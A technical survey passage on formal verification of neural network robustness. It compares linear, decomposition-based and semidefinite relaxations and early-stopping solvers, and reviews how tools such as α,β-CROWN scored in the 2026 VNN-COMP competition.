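In the seven rows without certified training, solving every linear program closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the rule's error bound and the attack's. Weak attacks do not explain the remaining gap. For the adversarial network B at ε = 0.1, the exact solver proved that the error is at most 34.37%, while solving the relaxation to optimality gave an upper bound of only 61.59%. So on at least 27% of the images, the network is robust but no choice of dual variables for this relaxation can prove it.

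The gain looks larger when measured in certificates. On the same network, the rule proves 28.7% of the images robust and the exact solutions prove 38.4%, which is a third more. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.03, the increase is about 40%. Stopping short of the exact solutions therefore loses a substantial share of the certificates, although 22 CPU-years is a lot of computation to avoid that loss.

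With certified training, however, solving the relaxation to optimality closes nearly all of the gap at ε = 0.3. The optimum is within a third of a percentage point of the true error, compared with 7 points for the rule. But this network also misclassifies 39% of unaltered images, so few people would want to use it.

A second test measured the largest ε that each verifier could certify on ten MNIST images and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives the mean ε, in thousandths, for a selection of the networks. The attack column gives the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

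| Network | Training | Rule only | Last program | All programs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 |
| MNIST, deep convolutional | ordinary | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 |
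| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | ordinary | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | adversarial | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | adversarial | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | certified | 67.34 | 72.27 | 77.84 | 157.01 |

These figures are rougher than the first set. There was no exact solver to show how much of the gap is due to the attack. The searches that used linear programs also stopped once they had found ε to a precision of 5% of the rule's value, and several of the reported gains are exactly 5%. But even in the row with the smallest gap, the attack's ε is almost 1.4 times the best certified one, so a 5% error doesn't change the conclusion.

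### Why hidden units need good bounds

In the nine-layer network with adversarial training, solving only the last program raised the certified ε by 6%, while solving the programs for the hidden units as well raised it by 37%. The gains differ because a bound can be made "tighter" in two ways. Better dual variables bring it nearer to the optimum of one fixed relaxation, while better limits on the hidden units give a different relaxation with a lower optimum.

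The limits l and u determine the triangle. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero, the triangle allows any output up to −ul/(u − l). In the example with two identical ReLUs this height is 2, so the relaxation proves that the difference never exceeds 3. If a cruder method had only established that s lies between −8 and 8, the height would be 4 and the relaxation's largest violation would be 4 − 3 = 1. Optimising the multipliers could not then prove the property, even though s never leaves [−4, 4].

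The exact values of a hidden unit's bounds matter even if the user only wants a yes or no. Tightening them shrinks the triangle used to relax the unit, which tightens the bounds in the next layer, and so on to the output. If the bounds show that the unit's input can't change sign, the unit needs no relaxation at all. At the output, only the sign matters, so lowering a bound from −0.1 to −1 doesn't change the answer.

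Solving the relaxations to optimality is difficult because there are so many of them. A classifier with ten classes has only nine violations to bound, but every hidden unit needs both a lower and an upper limit. Most verifiers therefore use propagation for the hidden units and the optimiser only for the output. BaDNB, the verifier introduced in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, computes the hidden units' limits only once, before it starts splitting, and even then uses fast rules. Its developers found that the time saved outweighed the lost tightness. Optimising the limits of hidden units is worthwhile, but that doesn't mean a verifier should repeat it for every part of a search.

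### Stopping before the optimum

A verifier could also stop partway through solving a linear program. Whether it then has a bound depends on whether it was working on the primal or the dual problem.

A primal method, which works on the original problem, moves through points of the relaxation towards the one with the largest violation. In the example, the point with s = 4 and both ReLUs at 4 gives a violation of −3. This proves nothing, because the relaxation's true maximum is −1. A primal solution can underestimate the maximum until it reaches the optimum, so only then does it give an upper bound. A dual method approaches the same maximum from above, and every point on the way gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer the dual when the relaxation isn't a linear program.

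Off-the-shelf software can also work on the dual. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) ran the commercial solver Gurobi with a time limit. The limit made the bounds much worse without a comparable saving in time, because each step of Gurobi's dual simplex method is so slow.

Their own method uses many steps that each take little computation. It splits the network between layers, giving each hidden unit's input two copies: the value that the previous layer computes and the value that the ReLU receives. The copies are equal in the real network, but the dual problem lets them differ and adds their difference, weighted by a multiplier, to the objective, much as the first section did with μ. Each iteration works as follows.

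1. With the prices fixed, the problem separates into pieces with simple solutions. The best point of the input box is a corner, which the signs of the coefficients identify. For an unstable ReLU, the best point is one of the triangle's three corners, so the program tries all three.
2. The sum of these solutions is a valid bound on v*, whatever the prices are.
3. Wherever two copies disagree, the program adjusts the price in proportion to the difference, and starts again.

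A step can make the bound worse, but the algorithm can keep the best bound found so far. The dual variables can also start at values that reproduce the bound from CROWN or a similar propagation method. Each step uses much the same arithmetic as running a network forwards and backwards, so one graphics processor can handle several hundred linear programs at once.

Dvijotham and colleagues' earlier dual method has the same optimum, but Bunel and colleagues prove that their own bound is at least as tight when both methods use the same multipliers on the constraints linking the layers. They also compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network, with the same average running time for each. The new method ran for 740 iterations and the older one for 1,040, yet the new method's bounds were consistently tighter. A variant called the proximal method, which penalises the squared disagreement, ran for only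 400 iterations, but its bounds were tighter still on average.

### How much tightness a search can use

These bounds are most useful inside branch and bound, where a weak bound leads to extra splits instead of a failed proof. Bunel and colleagues replaced Gurobi with their method in BaBSR, the branch-and-bound verifier from the previous section. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the average time fell from 3,007 to 385 seconds, and the share of properties left unsolved after an hour fell from 54% to 6.8%. But Gurobi ran on one processor core, while the new method ran on a graphics processor.

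*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* repeated the comparison with Gurobi running on six cores and added a version that uses only propagation rules. The table gives the average number of parts each version examined and the percentage of properties it had not solved after an hour.

| How each part's bound is computed | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
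|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation rules only | 725,628 parts, 66% unsolved | 736,415 parts, 84% unsolved | 382,353 parts, 53% unsolved |
| Decomposition, 100 proximal steps | 166,478 parts, 20% unsolved | 80,704 parts, 10% unsolved | 18,140 parts, 3% unsolved |
| Exact solution by Gurobi | 7,014 parts, 25% unsolved | 2,737 parts, 17% unsolved | 848 parts, 7% unsolved |

Propagation processes the most parts but solves the fewest properties. Its comparison with decomposition is fair because both ran on a graphics processor. The advantage of decomposition over exact solutions is harder to interpret because those two methods ran on different hardware. The benchmark also favours good bounds, because its designers chose each ε to make the problem fairly difficult for BaBSR. This removed the easy properties that a propagation rule could have settled at once.

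The first iterations improve the bound most, but splitting also helps less as the search goes deeper. BaDNB therefore starts with few iterations per part and increases the number when it estimates that extra iterations would improve the bound more than another split would in the same time.

### Relaxations that link several units

None of these methods gets past the barrier on any one part. Besides splitting, a verifier can get past it by using a relaxation with a better optimum. One way to build such a relaxation is to add linear inequalities that involve several units at once, which gives a multi-neuron relaxation. Semidefinite relaxations, which use quadratic constraints, can also account for interactions within a layer.

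The two identical ReLUs, with outputs a and b, show what this can achieve. The inequality a − b ≤ 0 is true for every input, but the triangles don't imply it. Adding it lowers the relaxation's largest violation from −1 to v*, which is −3. The inequality would also let the relaxation prove the first section's stricter property, that the difference never exceeds 1, which the triangles alone cannot prove.

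The drawback is that the verifier has to find valid inequalities for each of many groups of units. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do this for only two or three units in one layer. They choose the units with a score adapted from a branching heuristic, reasoning that a unit worth splitting on probably has a triangle that is too loose.

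The method forms sums of the chosen units with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero. There are 4 such sums for two units and 20 for three. The method computes an upper bound on each sum and improves it by gradient steps on a dual problem. It then repeats the calculation with the units' phases fixed in every possible way and keeps the loosest bound, which is valid because every input falls under one of these cases. Finally, it solves linear programs with the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

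Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as a step before the search. They compared it with plain DeepPoly and with a version that applies the same technique to nearly all units. On 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with almost four hours allowed for each, the partial method solved 301, DeepPoly 202 and the full version 94.

The results varied widely between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of a negative input, the partial method solved 98 of 100 questions, DeepPoly solved 33 and the full version solved none. On a network that combines ReLU, sign and maximum units, the partial method and DeepPoly each solved 18 of 36. The full version was the best method on a network with multiplication and softmax units, where it solved all 36 questions and the partial method solved 29. However, it took an average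 of 6,485 seconds per solved question, compared with 54 for the partial method.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from linking units. DeepPoly is a propagation rule and doesn't reach the optimum of the single-unit relaxation, while the partial method also solves linear programs to tighten the limits on hidden units. The 2019 experiment showed that tightening limits this way can help considerably without any new kind of inequality. A fairer baseline would solve the same linear programs without the multi-neuron inequalities.

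## Stopping a semidefinite solver early

Semidefinite relaxations extend the idea of linking units by tracking the product of every pair of values in a network. They can prove robustness where the triangle relaxation almost always fails, but standard solvers run out of memory on all but small networks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues avoided this problem in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) by not requiring an exact solution, since verification only needs a bound. Their solver improves the bound step by step and can stop once the bound is low enough.

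### Quadratic constraints for a ReLU

A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) ≤ 0.

The first two constraints make a and a − z non-negative, so their product cannot be negative. The third then forces the product to be zero, so a equals either 0 or z. Since a is at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two. A range l ≤ a ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (a − l)(a − u) ≤ 0.

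A small network shows what the quadratic constraint adds. Its inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The largest output is 2, for example at (1, 0). The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 2.5, so v* = −0.5. Both ReLU inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the upper lines of the two triangles add up to x1 + 2, which reaches 3 when x1 = 1. The triangle relaxation therefore has a maximum violation of 0.5 and cannot prove the property.

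In the real network a(z − a) = 0, so adding λa(z − a) to a unit's output changes nothing. Now let a be any number at all. For λ above zero, the largest value of a + λa(z − a) is (1 + λz)²/(4λ). Adding this up for the two units, with inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, gives

x1 + λ(x1² + x2²)/2 + 1/(2λ),

which is at most 1 + λ + 1/(2λ) for the allowed inputs. The violation is therefore at most λ + 1/(2λ) − 1.5, and every λ from 1/2 to 1 proves the property. The best choice, λ = 1/√2, lowers the bound to about −0.09.

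### From products to a matrix

For a larger network, the constant 1, the inputs and the outputs of all the units form a list, y. The products of all pairs of entries in y form a square matrix, and the quadratic constraints are linear in its entries. The matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row). Dropping only the rank condition gives the semidefinite relaxation, which Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed for robustness in 2018.

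In the example, the maximum violation over this relaxation is √2 − 1.5, or about −0.09, which is also the bound from the best λ. The relaxation is tighter than the triangle but not exact, since v* = −0.5. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions, but for the different problem of finding the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that brings the output close to a chosen target. Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose with several hidden layers.

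### A valid bound from any multipliers

The last step in the small example maximised a simple expression over two inputs. In a real network, this step maximises a quadratic function of thousands of variables over a box, which is NP-hard in general. Dathathri and colleagues replace this maximum with an upper bound that depends on a single eigenvalue.

They first rescale every input and unit output to lie between −1 and 1. With N such values, the list y has N + 1 entries, and the square of each entry is at most 1. Next they add the constraints to the violation, each with a non-negative multiplier. Call these multipliers λ. The result is a quadratic function of y,

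c + ½ yᵀMy,

where the number c and the matrix M depend on λ. By weak duality, its maximum over the box is at least v*.

Now choose a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of y, and let K be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

½ yᵀMy = ½ Σ κᵢyᵢ² − ½ yᵀ(K − M)y.

The first term on the right is at most ½ Σ κᵢ, because yᵢ² ≤ 1. If K − M has no negative eigenvalues, the second term cannot raise the total, so v* ≤ c + ½ Σ κᵢ.

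If the smallest eigenvalue of K − M is negative, say −δ, adding δ to every κᵢ raises all the eigenvalues by δ and removes the problem. The bound becomes

v* ≤ c + ½ Σ κᵢ + ½(N + 1)δ,

with δ = 0 if there was no negative eigenvalue. This holds for every non-negative λ and κ. A solver can therefore try any such values without first making K − M positive semidefinite, which would be expensive to enforce at every step. The best values reach the optimum of the 2018 relaxation exactly, so the reformulation loses no tightness.

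The correction can be large. For a network with 10,000 values, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 raises the bound by about 0.5. Much of the solver's work is finding multipliers that keep the negative eigenvalue close to zero.

### The subgradient algorithm

The bound is a convex function of λ and κ, but it has kinks where the smallest eigenvalue is repeated. Dathathri and colleagues minimise it with subgradients, which replace gradients at such points.

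1. A bound propagation method supplies limits on every unit.
2. The solver sets λ to zero and uses a formula for the best κ at that point.
3. At each step, the Lanczos method, an iterative algorithm for eigenvalues, finds an approximate eigenvector v for the smallest eigenvalue of K − M.
4. The solver treats v as fixed, calculates how the bound changes with λ and κ, and takes a step that lowers it. It resets any negative multiplier to zero.
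5. It keeps the best multipliers found so far and stops when the bound is low enough or the step limit runs out.

The Lanczos method only needs the product of M with one vector at a time, not the matrix M itself. Deep learning software already provides automatic differentiation, which computes each product with about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. The core of the program takes about 100 lines of code.

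Avoiding the matrix saves a lot of memory. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs, treat the roughly n² entries of the matrix as unknowns, where n is the number of neurons. Each step solves a system of equations with about n⁴ coefficients, and the running time grows as n⁶. For a network with 10,000 activations, Dathathri and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10 petabytes of memory. Their method stores neither the system nor the matrix, so its memory use grows in proportion to n.

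The solver can still take many steps. The limit was 15,000 for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On one graphics processor, a problem took at most about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and three hours for a convolutional one. Most problems finished sooner because the solver could stop once it found a proof.

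### Making the final bound rigorous

An approximate eigenvalue is good enough to choose the next step, but not to prove a property. The Lanczos estimate is the value of vᵀ(K − M)v for some unit vector v, and no unit vector gives a value below the true smallest eigenvalue, so any error makes the estimate too high. The correction δ is then too small, and a result just below zero may not be a valid bound.

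Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the bound at the end with a full eigendecomposition. On one CIFAR-10 network this took five minutes, against 0.1 seconds for the Lanczos method, so it would be far too slow to repeat at every step. The two versions of the bound differed by 0.14 on average, while the gap between the verified bound and the attack averaged 0.60. Dathathri and colleagues consider the difference small, but it is nearly a quarter of the gap, and for a network close to the threshold it could make a failed proof look successful.

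The full decomposition in this final check works on the whole matrix, so memory use is linear only during the search for multipliers. The decomposition also runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the factor N + 1 in the bound multiplies any rounding error in the eigenvalue. For networks too large for even one decomposition, the paper suggests using high-confidence error limits for the Lanczos method, though the proof would then hold only with high probability.

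### How much the method proved

The experiments used networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. The fully connected networks have about 1,000 activations, the smaller convolutional design about 10,000, and the larger one about 20,000. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method proved robust. The attack column gives the percentage that survived a strong attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage any sound verifier could prove robust.

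| Network and training | ε | Attack (at most) | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional, adversarial | 0.3 | 80.0 | 43.4 | 0.2 |
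| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

"Mixed" training averages the losses on altered and unaltered images. The fourth and sixth rows show the main results, rounded in the paper's abstract to increases from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

The network in the second row is network B from the 22-CPU-year experiment. Solving the triangle relaxation to optimality had proved 38.4% of its images robust. The semidefinite method uses a stronger relaxation and proved about twice as many, even without solving it to optimality. It also proved more than that experiment's exact solver, which managed 65.6%. Dathathri and colleagues list 34.4% for that solver, but this looks like a mistake, since 34.37% was its upper bound on the error.

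A comparison with an interior-point solver on ten MNIST images and the three-layer network shows how much early stopping loosened the bounds. The exact optimum of the relaxation was 0.80 above the attack's violation on average, and the early-stopped bound was only 0.10 above that optimum. Running the solver to the end would therefore have gained little on this network. Better limits on the hidden units helped much more. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, the propagation rule from the previous section, raised verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. This also explains most of the method's lead over the 82% that the 2018 work reported for the same network with an interior-point solver.

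The convolutional networks are too large for that comparison, so nobody knows how much of their gap to the attack comes from the relaxation and how much from stopping early. The gap is 7 percentage points for the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and 31 points for the larger CIFAR-10 network. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap keeps growing with network size, and conclude that larger networks need a better formulation or a better optimiser.

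The method also handles quadratic violations. One experiment used the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an image from a short code. The property to verify was that the squared reconstruction error stays below a threshold when the code changes slightly. The semidefinite method verified this for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

### When deeper networks defeat the solver

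Interior-point solvers face another obstacle besides memory. They work with matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive, and usually rely on the relaxation containing at least one such matrix, a condition called strict feasibility. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that the relaxations of deep networks tend to lose strict feasibility.

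The experiments used networks with 20 units per layer, trained on tiny versions of MNIST images. For each verification problem, they measured how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix could be. This maximum averaged about 0.00002 for two layers and 0.0000000035 for eight, and it was zero up to numerical error from ten layers on. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, the solver finished only 18% of the ten-layer problems and none of the 16-layer ones.

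One cause is a unit that outputs zero for every allowed input and whose upper limit is also zero. The constraints then force its squared value in the matrix to be zero, so every allowed matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Deleting such units beforehand helps, but quick bounds don't find them all.

Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies. Dropping the limits on the hidden units was the simplest and worked best. Unlike the triangle relaxation, the quadratic constraints don't need these limits to describe a ReLU. In a second experiment on full-size MNIST images, two existing formulations solved 2% and 14% of the 10-layer problems and none of the 12-layer ones. Without the limits, the solver finished every problem with up to 12 layers and 66% of those with 16.

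Removing constraints can never improve a relaxation's optimum, but it lets the solver return an answer when it otherwise would not. Ueda and colleagues report only a small loss of tightness, but they measured it on problems that every method could solve, which excludes most of the deep networks. Their advice is also hard to reconcile with the eight percentage points that Dathathri and colleagues gained from better limits. Removing constraints and using better limits would be worth testing together on a deep network.

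Ueda and colleagues expect the loss of strict feasibility to harm first-order methods even more, though they did not test this. It may well slow such methods down, but the eigenvalue argument above does not use strict feasibility, so any bound that Dathathri's solver reaches is still valid. The loss is a bigger problem for an interior-point solver that has to confirm an optimum.

### Low-rank solutions and non-negative products

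Another way to save memory is to store the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. This method optimises the primal problem, and its result is not a bound until someone proves that it is the relaxation's global optimum. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses two columns and a tighter relaxation that also requires products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative.

The first section's network with two identical ReLUs shows what these extra constraints can do. Call the outputs a and b and the shared input s, between −4 and 4. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation lets a − b reach 2, which is no better than the triangle. Now let a′ = a − s and b′ = b − s, which are never negative. Since aa′ = bb′ = 0 and a − b = a′ − b′,

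(a − b)² = (a − b)(a′ − b′) = −ab′ − a′b.

If the relaxation requires ab′ and a′b to be non-negative, the right-hand side is at most zero. This forces a = b, and the relaxation becomes exact.

On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, the two-column method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. To prove that a solution is optimal, Zhang and colleagues search for multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix non-negative. Any such multipliers suffice, so this search can also stop early. However, they currently run it with an interior-point solver on a problem as large as the original one, so the fast solution times in the paper do not include the proof. The relaxation has a better optimum, but its certificate does not yet take less computation to find.

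### One problem for all the rival classes

A classifier with 100 classes normally needs 99 semidefinite programs per image, one for each rival. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They give each rival j a variable βⱼ that is 1 if j is the most dangerous class and 0 otherwise, and require these variables to add up to 1. The violation becomes

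Σ βⱼ(score of j) − (score of the true class).

The maximum is the worst violation over all the rivals, so a single upper bound at or below zero proves the image robust. The relaxation lets each βⱼ take fractional values, which loosens the bound, and adds inequalities to limit that looseness.

When there are many classes, combining them makes a certificate faster to compute. On a CIFAR-100 network, the method certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images at ε = 0.001, in an average of 35 minutes each. An earlier method that treats the rival classes separately took almost 26 hours on the one image tried.

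With the ten classes of MNIST, the results are mixed. On a network with nine layers of 200 units, the combined method certified 71 of 100 images, while the separate methods certified 56. On a network with nine layers of 100 units, it certified 25 of 96, while they certified 41. The fastest separate method was also five to ten times as fast as the combined method on these networks. The combined method's better result on the wider network probably comes more from extra inequalities than from combining the classes. On that network it used 60% of one family of inequalities, while the separate methods used 10% or none. These inequalities improve the relaxation's optimum, and solving one program per image leaves time to include more of them.

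### Keeping only some of the products

A relaxation can also reduce computation by keeping only part of the matrix. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the triangle relaxation and adds at most 32 products per hidden layer in its main setting. For each chosen pair of values p and q, it requires the square of the entry for pq to be no larger than the entry for p² times the entry for q². This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much more easily than a condition on the whole matrix.

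If all three relaxations use the same limits and linear constraints, the cone relaxation's optimum lies between those of the triangle and the full semidefinite relaxation. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, at ε = 0.1, the linear program certified 12% of the images, the cone relaxation 52% and the semidefinite relaxation 86%. The cone relaxation took 19 seconds per image, and the semidefinite relaxation took about five and a half hours with an interior-point solver. A first-order solver like Dathathri's would have been a stronger baseline.

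Maleki and colleagues also combine the three relaxations without changing any of them. For each rival class, their procedure tries the linear program first, then the cone relaxation and finally the semidefinite one, moving on to the next rival as soon as one gives a negative bound. If the semidefinite relaxation fails for any rival, the procedure stops and leaves the image uncertified. This certified the same 86% of images in 71 minutes per image, or 45 with a further shortcut. All of this saving comes from needing only a yes-or-no answer, since finding the tightest bound for each rival would still require solving every semidefinite program.

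When input changes are limited by their Euclidean norm, a semidefinite argument can improve bound propagation directly. The allowed inputs form a ball, but ordinary propagation builds its linear bounds for the box around it. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives linear bounds for the ball itself from the dual of a small semidefinite relaxation. This adds one multiplier per layer, and any non-negative value of the multiplier gives a valid bound.

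On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN raised verified accuracy from 2.5% to 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Attacks put the upper limit at 72.5%. Chiu and colleagues report that full semidefinite solvers still need too much computation above about 10,000 neurons. Where the full relaxation can run, it is still much tighter. On a small MNIST network, it proved 53% of the images robust in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to limit how fast the output can change, so the results don't show how SDP-CROWN would do on the kind of network that Dathathri and colleagues set out to verify.

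## The 2026 verification competition, which scores only verdicts

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, gives no credit for a bound that falls short of a proof. In 2026, a tool that lowered its upper bound on the violation only to 0.001 earned no points, the same as one that stopped at 1,000. Yet the four highest-ranked tools all compute bounds, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, works mainly by improving them.

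### How the competition scores a verdict

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, a correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points and a wrong verdict lost 150. An "unknown", a crash or a timeout scored zero. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. Finishing early earned no extra points. The organisers had dropped the speed bonus a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

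For each benchmark, the organisers added up every tool's points and rescaled the totals so that the best tool got 100. A negative total counted as zero. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 2,400. A benchmark with 12 control problems counted as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers.

Tools did not have to justify the verdict "holds", which counted as correct unless a rival produced a valid counterexample. A false "holds" could therefore earn full points. SobolBox, a one-person entry, relied on this openly. It samples inputs, uses optimisers to push the outputs towards a violation, and answers "holds" if it finds none. The largest violation it finds is only a lower bound on v*, which cannot prove that the property holds, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks. On a third,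 which tests image generators, the penalties for two wrong verdicts cancelled the points from its 19 correct ones.

The results on the benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, are open to a similar doubt. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. Its 200 answers here may all be right, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

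SoundnessBench addresses this weakness. Its designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, built in counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances but got the other wrong, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, and won the benchmark with 530.

### The leading tools

The table gives the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth of 13. The regular track had 3,373 instances. The last column includes answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample.

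| Place | Tool | Score | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won the smaller extended track, with a perfect 600. Vibecheck came second there with 574 and PyRAT third with 478.

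Their developers describe the top three as bounding tools that split the problem when a bound is too weak. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including a mixed-integer solver, branch and bound on a graphics processor, and slope optimisation in the style of α,β-CROWN. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT encloses the network's possible values in zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that a program can propagate through a layer with little computation. NeuralSAT is the closest of the four to the older satisfiability solvers because it learns clauses from failed branches, but it also relies on bounds.

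SuperSimple shows roughly how many instances bounds can settle without any splitting. It attacks the network, computes a bound by propagation, improves the bound by gradient ascent and then stops, even if the instance is still unsolved. The next table gives the number of instances each tool solved on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
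|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 149 |
| Encoded Boolean formulas | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 65 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 35 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
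| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The malware benchmark can be solved with hardly any search. But the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that plain propagation could verify. All 33 of SuperSimple's answers there were counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not explain the whole difference.

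NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 100 Boolean formula instances. The results therefore show no advantage for NeuralSAT's clause learning, which ought to suit these instances because each network encodes the kind of problem SAT solvers were built for.

### How α,β-CROWN reaches a verdict

α,β-CROWN combines several methods that its developers published separately. On a ReLU network, a typical run goes as follows.

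1. The tool attacks the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, the run is over.
2. Otherwise, the tool computes an upper bound on the violation with CROWN, the propagation method that encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines.
3. It improves the bound by gradient steps on the slopes α of the lower lines. It can tune the limits on hidden units in the same way.
4. If the bound is still above zero, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem by the sign of that unit's input.
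5. It bounds many parts at once on a graphics processor, with an extra multiplier β for each split.
6. It discards every part whose bound is at or below zero and splits the others again. If no parts remain, the property holds.

For smaller networks, the tool can instead pass its limits on the hidden units to a mixed-integer solver.

The multipliers in step 5 correct a weakness of plain propagation. When the tool splits on a unit, it can drop the triangle for that unit, but propagation still maximises over the whole input box, including inputs that the split has excluded.

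Suppose a part requires a unit's input s to be at least zero, and the violation there is −s − 1. The largest violation in this part is −1, at s = 0. If s ranges from −4 to 4 over the whole box, plain propagation takes s = −4 and returns a bound of 3. Now add βs to the violation, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative where s ≥ 0, so the sum is still an upper bound on the violation in this part. Over the whole box, its maximum is

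4|β − 1| − 1.

This is 3 at β = 0 and −1 at β = 1. Every β from 3/4 to 5/4 gives a bound at or below zero, so the tool can discard the part without finding the best value.

In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that the same argument works through all the layers of a network. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, even if the optimiser has not converged. They also prove that if the limits on the hidden units are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as solving the linear program with the split constraints. Tuning those limits as well can give a tighter bound than that linear program, because it changes the relaxation.

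The multipliers also help with parts that contain no inputs. If a part requires s ≥ 5 but s never exceeds 4, the term β(s − 5) is at most −β, so raising β lowers the bound without limit. Plain propagation often misses such contradictions and keeps splitting.

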